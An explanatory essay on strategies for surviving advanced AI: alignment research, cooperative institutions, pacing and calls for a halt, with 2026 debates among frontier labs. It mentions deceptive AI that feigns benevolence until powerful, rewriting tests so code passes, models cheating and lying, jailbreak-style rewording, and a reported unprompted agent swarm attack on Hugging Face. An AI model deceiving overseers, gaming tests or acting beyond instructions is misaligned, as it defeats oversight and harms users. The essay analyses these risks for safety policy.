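# How to prepare for advanced AI: alignment research, cooperative institutions and caution, compared with halting development

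## The four-part strategy and where it came from

Over about twenty-five years, researchers who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to overtake human ability have developed a four-part strategy for getting through that change safely. The first part is to research how to control very capable systems before anyone builds them. The second is to look for methods of control that keep working as the systems grow stronger. The third is to build institutions through which rival companies and states can cooperate. The fourth is to proceed cautiously, slowly enough for the other work to keep up.

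The strategy responds to a technical difficulty and a political one. The technical difficulty is that a system more capable than its makers may pursue goals they did not intend, and they may not find out in time. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) pointed out that an AI with unsafe goals might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful, since its makers would otherwise destroy it before it could achieve those goals. If that is right, good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of safety. The political difficulty is that a developer that stops to investigate a warning sign loses ground to competitors that do not.

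### Terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check it. Suppose a programmer asks an AI to repair a program until it passes its tests. An aligned system would repair the program, but a misaligned one might rewrite the tests so that they always pass, and a programmer who read only the test report could not tell the difference. Writers define the term differently. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it acts on the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole, while Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, mean only that it does what its developer intended. Under the narrower definition, alignment does not guarantee good results, because the developer may be malicious.

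A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including specialties as different as virology and law. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Burden et al. reproduce an estimate that the compute used for the leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, every 5.7 months until around 2015, and about every 9.9 months after that, or 2.3-fold a year.

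Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. It does not require a system to rewrite itself. In *Import AI 482*, a 2026 issue of a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a Chinese benchmark called AscendGYM, which measures how well AI can write the low-level programs that run on Huawei's AI chips. Faster programs allow more training on the same chips, so a model that writes them well helps build its successor.

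Capability restraint is any deliberate limit on how fast or how far AI capabilities advance, such as a legal cap on the compute used in a single training run. It can mean pacing, which slows progress so that safety work can keep up, or a halt, which stops the development of more capable systems permanently or until stated conditions are met. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats restraint as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with progress in safety and the ability to judge how much risk the next step carries. He includes restraint because safety work takes time, even if AI systems do most of it.

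### From Good to Friendly AI

According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing speculated in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good described how machines could surpass us. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

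The argument doesn't show how quickly machines would improve. Yudkowsky and colleagues grant that each machine may improve on the last by less and less as designers use up the easy improvements. They still thought a fast intelligence explosion was likely, partly because the necessary software might arrive when there was already more than enough hardware to run it.

Good's practical advice was nearly the opposite of caution. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good treats controlling the machine as a proviso. Over much of the later history, people came to see that proviso as the hard part.

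Eliezer Yudkowsky went through that change himself. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012) in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and he set out design features for a benevolent mind in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The institute later stopped trying to bring about advanced AI and turned to its dangers, though Burden et al. could not establish exactly when.

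By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues had set out most of the four-part strategy in a few pages. They wanted research done in advance, aimed at guaranteeing what a system is trying to do rather than what it will achieve. Nobody could have shown by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. They also wanted a system's motives to survive self-improvement, through perhaps a million successive changes to its code. They were fairly hopeful about this, because an agent that can foresee how a change would affect its goals will usually protect them. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people killed. An agent would protect bad goals for the same reason, which is why they thought the original choice of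 goals mattered so much.

Yudkowsky and colleagues also recommended research on international cooperation to avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. They did not recommend restricting AI itself. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed in 2000 that the world restrict such technologies, but they replied that a treaty doing so would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it gives.

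### Bostrom's strategic chapters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached a similar view of bans some years earlier. His *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that nobody can reliably suppress a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, a strategy he named differential technological development. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons.

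The principle's recommendations depend heavily on what its user fears most. In 2002 Bostrom was worried about self-replicating nanotechnology, and he listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that once it existed it could help with the other dangers. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now put it on that list. He also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, since a ban can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people. And he doubts that anyone can sort technologies into protective and dangerous with much confidence. Even a missile shield can be dangerous, because the country behind it can strike first with less fear of retaliation.

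Guest and colleagues restate the principle for AI as a ratio, saying that safeguards should advance quickly relative to capabilities. The same problem arises here, because alignment work often makes a system more useful as well as safer, so some of it also advances capabilities. They want public funders to support the work that reduces risk most relative to how much it increases usefulness, because companies will pay for work that makes systems more useful themselves.

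Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) returns to differential development in its fourteenth chapter, now with safety as the technology that had to come first. Bostrom explained why in a talk that the Daily Grail reprinted in part. He said that making a superintelligent AI is very hard, and that making it safe is a further challenge. The danger is that somebody solves the first problem without solving the safety problem, so people should work out as much of the safety problem as they can beforehand.

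Chapter 14 also contains his case for collaboration, which Grace (2015) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 28*. If several projects are close to success and the first to finish gains a great deal, each has a reason to cut back on safety to improve its chance of winning. Bostrom modelled a team's performance as its capability minus a penalty for the precautions it takes. Grace noticed that, read literally, this model implies no team would take precautions, even without rivals, because they only reduce performance. But the winner has to live with the result, and winning may be worth nothing to a team that took no precautions, so a race should produce too little safety but not necessarily none.

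Collaboration would relieve this pressure, and Bostrom expected it to have other benefits: slower progress, less damage from conflict, freer exchange of safety ideas and a fairer division of the gains. He thought a fair division might be easier to agree on than it sounds, because extra wealth is worth less to someone who already has plenty. The best time to start collaborating is early, while nobody knows who will be ahead and everyone has some reason to want fair terms, although few people think the matter important then. For that stage Bostrom proposed only a norm, the common good principle, under which developers would build superintelligence solely for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

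Miles Brundage, whose comments appear alongside the summary, thought parts of this depended on unstated assumptions. A secretive international project makes sense if the last steps to superintelligence are quick, but much less sense if they are slow and difficult. The simple model of a race also leaves out the possibility that safety and capability might support each other, for example if customers preferred to buy from careful firms.

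The last chapter, "Crunch time", is about what to work on first. Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015) summarizes Bostrom's argument that a discovery is valuable to the extent that having it sooner matters. Most theorems in mathematics can wait for later and better-equipped minds, but a method for keeping AI safe is of little use if it comes after the AI. Bostrom favors problems with deadlines, projects that are good across many scenarios and moral views, and places where extra work makes a real difference. He thought two kinds of work met these tests best. One was strategic analysis, especially the search for considerations that could show that a seemingly good plan is bad. The other was building up a group of capable people and donors who could respond as more became known. He ranked technical safety research after these, among other measures that might be cost-effective.

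Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, did not think the work was urgent. He compared work on AI turning evil to work on overpopulation on Mars, a problem perhaps hundreds of years off and impossible to make progress on now. One member of the reading group thought this position partly reasonable but saw a flaw in the comparison. Overcrowding on Mars would be obvious, but it might not be obvious when safety research had become possible, and that might happen only after the research was needed.

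### The pause letter

Restraint was still a fringe idea when *Superintelligence* came out. Nielsen quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2014 that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research and that such regulation would be infeasible and misdirected. He wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values".

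Deep learning then changed what restraint would involve. Yudkowsky and colleagues had suspected that AI was mainly a software problem awaiting new insight, but from 2012 the gains came from large neural networks trained with enormous amounts of compute. Because these networks learn from data and nobody writes them line by line, the 2010 hope of inspecting a system's motives became harder to realise. Their need for compute also weakened the old objection to bans, which Bostrom had limited to technologies that do not need rare materials or large manufacturing plants, since the most advanced chips do need such plants. Nielsen notes that a single company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing these chips, and that the United States has used this to restrict sales to China. Carlsmith considers the supply chain a significant source of leverage, but adds that research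 on algorithms is much harder to police and that better algorithms make any compute that escapes control more potent.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) was the first mass appeal for restraint. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Other AI development could continue. The letter combined this short halt with institution-building, calling for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of compute, liability for harm and public funding for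 safety research. Six months was very little time for all this, and nobody in 2023 knew how to show that a system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was building models. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, also signed (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). The number of signatories eventually passed 31,000.

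The leading developers kept training and no government imposed a moratorium, but the letter's subject did move into ordinary politics. Guest and colleagues list three later developments in 2023: a statement by hundreds of scientists and public figures that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, a poll in which 70% of Americans agreed with it, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments including those of China and the United States acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. A 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, with 134,015 signatures, goes further and calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Proposals for a treaty followed, and in 2026 there were calls for a slower pace.

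### Where AI stands, and four positions

As of December 2026, AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading frontier companies, which train the most capable models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that in early 2023, when the pause letter appeared, the best models did little better than guessing on science questions that demand reasoning, and that two years later the best models outscored experts with doctorates. Ng argued for waiting because advanced AI was far off, but it is now much closer. AI also writes code for building its successors, so the first steps of recursive self-improvement are part of normal engineering, and any decision about pace now applies to work already under way.

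People who accept that much divide into roughly four camps. Some favour the four-part strategy of preparing, cooperating and going carefully. Some would halt development until advanced AI has been shown to be safe. Others would build it quickly, because they expect great benefits or fear that a less scrupulous rival will build it first. Others would rely on making society better able to absorb shocks and on the ordinary reform of laws and institutions.

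The camps disagree partly about the danger of advanced AI, but advocates of preparation and advocates of a halt often describe it in similar terms. They differ on whether researchers can solve alignment while capabilities keep growing. That depends on whether useful research is possible now or must wait for later AI systems to do it, and on whether methods that work on today's models will work on much stronger ones. Both strategies require rivals to hold back, so both depend on whether rivals have reason to and whether verification (each party checking that the others keep an agreement) can detect cheating. Those who would build quickly doubt that it can. They also ask how much time a slowdown would gain and what people would lose in the meantime, such as cures for diseases and a lead over rivals.

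## The case for preparing and proceeding carefully

Supporters of the four-part strategy think the danger of advanced AI depends largely on how people build it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a developer's safeguards affect whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon. He also argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, deciding whether AI is worth the risk requires asking how people will build it.

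Supporters also expect very large benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying AI would delay any such cures, which is one reason he wants to slow development rather than stop it.

Another reason is that if one careful developer stopped, others would probably carry on. The blogger Scott Alexander based a strategy on this point in a 2026 essay. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, summarises it in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, where SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that in many of the futures that go well, safety-minded companies handled a race competently. He therefore argues that people should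 campaign for a pause while preparing not to get one, and avoid steps that would leave everyone worse off if the campaign failed, such as urging all safety-minded researchers to quit the leading companies. Mowshowitz disagrees about quitting but accepts that much of the hope lies in futures without a pause.

The fact that others would build the technology doesn't show that it is right to join them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) isn't sure whether joining can be right, but he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. On this view, rivals' behaviour is as much a reason to work on cooperation as to build.

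Finally, preparation helps in most of the futures people might face, as Joe Carlsmith argues in his 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and people can't change its difficulty, only how competently they respond to it. Carlsmith therefore treats the overall chance of success as an average of the chances of succeeding at each possible level of difficulty, weighted by how likely each level is.

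Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is easy, a 40% chance that it is hard and a 20% chance that it is extremely hard, and that the chances of success in these cases are 95%, 50% and 5%. The overall chance of success is then 59%. If preparation raises the chance of success in the hard case from 50% to 75%, the overall chance rises to 69%. Doubling the chance of success in the extremely hard case, from 5% to 10%, adds only one percentage point. Carlsmith similarly doubts that safety under the worst technical assumptions is the best target for extra effort, although he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard and wants people to work on that case too.

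The result depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who gives the hardest case 90% and the other two 5% each would gain little more than one point from the same preparation, and so has much more reason to want a halt.

### Carlsmith's three security factors

In Carlsmith's framework, preparation has to keep each developer's capability frontier within its safety range. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. Three "security factors" determine whether a developer can keep its frontier within that range.

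- **Safety progress** extends the range. It includes better control over an AI's motives, limits on what a rogue system could do, and stronger defences in the outside world.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
- **Capability restraint** keeps the frontier from moving past the range.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry a slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers can melt the slime safely with a heat lamp, but it is hard to see and they have only a weak flashlight. The slime represents loss of control over AI, the lamp represents safety progress, and the flashlight represents risk evaluation. Restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until they have melted the slime in front of them.

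The factors can partly substitute for one another. Suppose a developer can safely build systems up to level 60 on some scale, but its tests for that limit may be wrong by 10 points in either direction. A reading of 60 could mean a true limit of 50, so a careful developer has to stop at 50. If better tests cut the error to 2 points, the developer can go to 58 without improving its safety methods. Better safety methods would also let it go further, by raising the limit itself.

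But no factor can replace the others completely. A developer that only waits will face the same danger when it starts again. One that can detect danger but can't stop gains little from the warning. One with excellent safety methods can still build a system that those methods can't make safe. The factors also help each other. Restraint gives researchers time to improve methods and tests, and much of what they learn while making a system safe also helps them judge whether it is safe.

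The four parts of the strategy fit this framework fairly well. Early alignment research and the search for methods that keep working on stronger systems are both safety progress. The search also relies heavily on risk evaluation, because researchers have to forecast how a method will perform on systems that don't exist yet. Caution is restraint by a single developer. Institutions matter because each developer has its own frontier and its own safety range, so one company's caution doesn't protect anyone from a careless rival. Institutions can spread safety research and good tests, and they can reduce the competitive disadvantage of restraint by applying it to all companies.

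In his 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith puts most weight on "building the brakes", meaning developing the ability to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. He doesn't conclude that developers should slow down as much as possible. But he says that opponents who accept that humanity would need a slowdown to survive in some realistic futures, and still reject restraint, are planning to die in those futures.

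He also lists ways restraint could do harm. An international regime might concentrate power in a few hands, or democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states. A badly run effort could cause a backlash without improving safety. Progress held back for years could arrive all at once, before society had adapted to it.

Another difficulty with pacing is that it may need more elaborate institutions than a halt, even though it asks developers to give up less. Carlsmith calls stopping all progress "red-lighting" and approving a further step once it is safe "green-lighting". Countries that want only to red-light need to check that nobody is advancing, but to green-light they also need a trusted body to evaluate new systems. He thinks such a body might need access to the participants' algorithms and other secrets. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and listing these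 difficulties makes the case for restraint more credible than simply endorsing it would.

### Preparing for more than misalignment

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would have a great deal to prepare for even if AI were perfectly aligned. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. To illustrate, they imagine the century from 1925 happening in ten years. At that speed, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would pass in about 31 hours.

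They call the decisions that such a period would bring "grand challenges". Some are dangers, such as new weapons of mass destruction and dictatorships that use AI so that they no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Others are new questions, such as who may claim resources in space and what people owe to digital beings if those beings have moral standing. The challenges also include opportunities, such as better ways for societies to reason and decide together.

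MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should leave many of these questions to superintelligent advisers, but not all of them, because some decisions will come before the advisers are good enough and some opportunities close early. A small group could seize power before anyone has reliable AI advice on how to stop it. It is also easier to agree on fair rules for space while nobody knows who will get there first, and Bostrom gave the same reason for starting to collaborate early. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend work now on preventing extreme concentrations of power, on AI tools that improve decisions, and on principles for digital minds and space.

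This broadens the case for caution, because even if alignment turned out to be easy and safety researchers needed little extra time, legislatures and courts might still need a lot. Carlsmith allows for this with a fourth factor, "backdrop capacity", meaning how well a civilisation functions in general. The argument is weaker if progress speeds up only modestly, because ordinary institutions could then deal with many of these problems as they arose. Even then, rules against a seizure of power would be useful.

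### The turn towards pacing in 2026

For most of its history, the four-part strategy offered little guidance on how to slow down. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* that in January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. By September he was calling for a slowdown.

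Employees of the frontier companies acted first, publishing *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, which 1,386 of them eventually signed. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop those technical and political tools.

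The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or specify what the tools should be, what evidence should trigger their use or who should decide. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thinks this was why so many people could sign. One signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another, Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

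The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. But most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz reproduces a count, made soon after publication with staff numbers from LinkedIn, which found that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind had signed. The statement is good evidence that many senior researchers were worried, but much weaker evidence about the companies' staff as a whole.

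Soares called the statement progress but thought its wording was too soft. He objected to the word "pace" and wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought many people would not have signed a statement that included the word "stop".

Meanwhile, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of rapid development, said developers "may have to pace" their work so that society could protect itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling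 responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

In the first of his two essays, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. It caused little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. Anthropic and other companies had seen milder incidents, so he thought every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

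He also explained why he had seen little sense in the 2023 pause letter. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do show the relevant failures, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. With more time, then, researchers would study these models. The 2023 pause could still have been useful, because the letter's signatories also wanted time to create regulators and auditing, which don't require a misbehaving model to study.

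His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
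3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps need not happen strictly in that order. Under the pacing Amodei described, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

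Amodei's rivals responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published at 10 a.m. in Washington. About an hour later Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Musk's company SpaceX also develops AI, and he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that companies needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

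These endorsements involved little commitment. None of the three posts set a limit, and the companies had not agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know that the campaign was an election tactic or a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should set its own pace. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. A leader has an interest in rules that hold its rivals in place, which is a good reason for someone else to write the rules but doesn't show that a slower pace would be a mistake.

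In October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, explained why a leaked draft bill from the company left out pacing. He said some of the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to put them into legislation, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for such a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes his argument for the speed limit, which treats the use of AI to develop AI as a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other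 extreme, AI would design its successor, which would design the next, without any human understanding or intervention, and Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do this. He would draw a line between these extremes by requiring a waiting period before a much more capable new model may help improve later ones.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas. He also thinks that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Mowshowitz, who criticises Amodei on much else, strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

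Amodei still rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason counts against a pause by one company or country, but much less against a verified pause that included China. His case depends most on the third, because the benefits can't justify continuing if the systems can't be made safe. People who want a halt deny that developers can build powerful AI safely, or think nobody knows enough to claim that they can.

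Since then, the companies have begun to discuss what a limit would measure. In November Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to cross common limits until they reached agreed milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. He would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that the companies divide text into units of different sizes, so comparing their scores directly would be misleading. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he also warned of three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Companies rarely share such data, so the exchange is stronger evidence of cooperation than the September endorsements,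 but the companies have not yet agreed on a limit.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's role in this strategy is based on what Amodei calls the "race to the top", the idea that a company can compete at the frontier and, by being visibly careful, push its rivals to be careful too. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

The pressure works partly through hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can apply similar pressure. Rivals can also copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its reports on risk help the public judge all developers.

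Mowshowitz objects that a leading company pushes its rivals not only to adopt its safety practices but also to build superintelligence sooner. This might be a good trade if the best of those practices were sufficient, but he thinks they are "woefully inadequate". If so, the leader has helped everyone reach the danger sooner with protections that won't work.

Amodei accepts that the tension is real, but replies that a leading company can do more to raise others' standards, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out both sides of an October exchange in which Amodei defended this record against Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had pointed to $500 billion in compute deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the removal of Anthropic's commitment to slow or stop on its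 own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei cited the company's support for California's AI safety law when such laws were unpopular, its strict safeguards against biological misuse, its delay in releasing a model called Mythos, and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. He called the spending ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and said dropping the commitment was necessary for flexibility.

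His list shows that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety. It can't show that the company has reduced risk overall, because that also depends on how much its work speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems, which nobody in this exchange has measured. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works from second place, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for leading, since a company slightly behind the frontier might keep much of its influence and speed up the field less.

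Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, thinks the strategy also distorts judgement. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Each step was easier to justify if competitors were untrustworthy, so the company had a reason to keep believing they were. Zarkesh credits the company with real sacrifices, including delaying its next frontier training run and moving many researchers to safety, but believes its distrust of OpenAI and of China has held back cooperation.

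Critics outside the company find the same problem in the basic plan. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, sees little practical difference between accelerating so that one's country dominates and accelerating so that the good companies have time for safety work. He finds the second motive more thoughtful but points out that both groups build powerful AI as fast as they can. The second plan also requires a lead long enough to use for safety work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects its lead to be less than a month. If that is right, a company can't gain much time for safety by getting ahead and then slowing down alone. It would need its rivals to slow down too, which is what Amodei now proposes.

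### How far domestic action can go

Supporters of pacing disagree about how much one country can achieve. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement but wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally", and that a bad version could make things worse. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start domestically by requiring companies to disclose more about training, internal use and safeguards, because the public can't make democratic decisions about pace without that information, though he thinks transparency alone won't solve an international race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government became involved.

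Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though fairly pessimistic about both. Some of the difference comes from trust, since a government can inspect companies under its own laws, while rival states have to worry about work that inspectors never see.

Amodei's position on international cooperation has also changed. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Decoder noted that at the time he framed cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to separate themselves from autocracies. By November he also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

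His September essay shows why he needs both. He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because any further delay would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. Export controls may lengthen that lead and so let democracies slow down more on their own. But unless the lead is already a year or more, this can't provide the extra year or two he wants for alignment research, and China would have to slow down too. The controls could make that harder to arrange, since they give Chinese leaders a reason to suspect that a shared limit proposed by the United States is just a way to protect its own advantage.

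## The case for halting until safety is shown

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers can't build powerful AI safely. Advocates of a halt instead want development to stop now and resume only when someone has shown that it is safe. They argue that a developer that waits for proof of danger may get that proof from a system it can no longer control.

### Three kinds of halt

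People who call for a halt may want any of three things, and arguments against one of them often miss the others.

A lasting ban would prohibit superintelligence with no plan ever to build it. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes one route to such a ban, in which people first win a global pause and then "fortify" it so that it can last indefinitely. The objection that a halt would permanently give up the benefits of superintelligence applies only to a lasting ban.

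A conditional prohibition would last until certain conditions held, such as agreement among scientists that developers can proceed safely. Its supporters may want superintelligence eventually. The main difficulty is deciding what would count as meeting the conditions and who would judge.

A negotiating pause would stop development soon, perhaps in one country at first, to allow time for talks on a slower international programme. If the talks failed and rivals were racing ahead, development could resume without anyone having shown that it was safe. The fear of handing the lead to China applies most directly to this kind of pause, because one country may have to stop before the other has agreed to anything.

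### The argument for stopping short

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", it will lead to human extinction. Their MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025) quote this thesis at the start of their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but rest their own case on a weaker premise, arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

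The case for halting begins with the state of alignment research. Training automatically adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can read a model's goals from those numbers or set them by hand. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not yet solved much easier problems than this. Users can still word requests so that models produce what their developers tried to block, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite efforts to stop them. These failures are good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence about how hard alignment will prove with more time.

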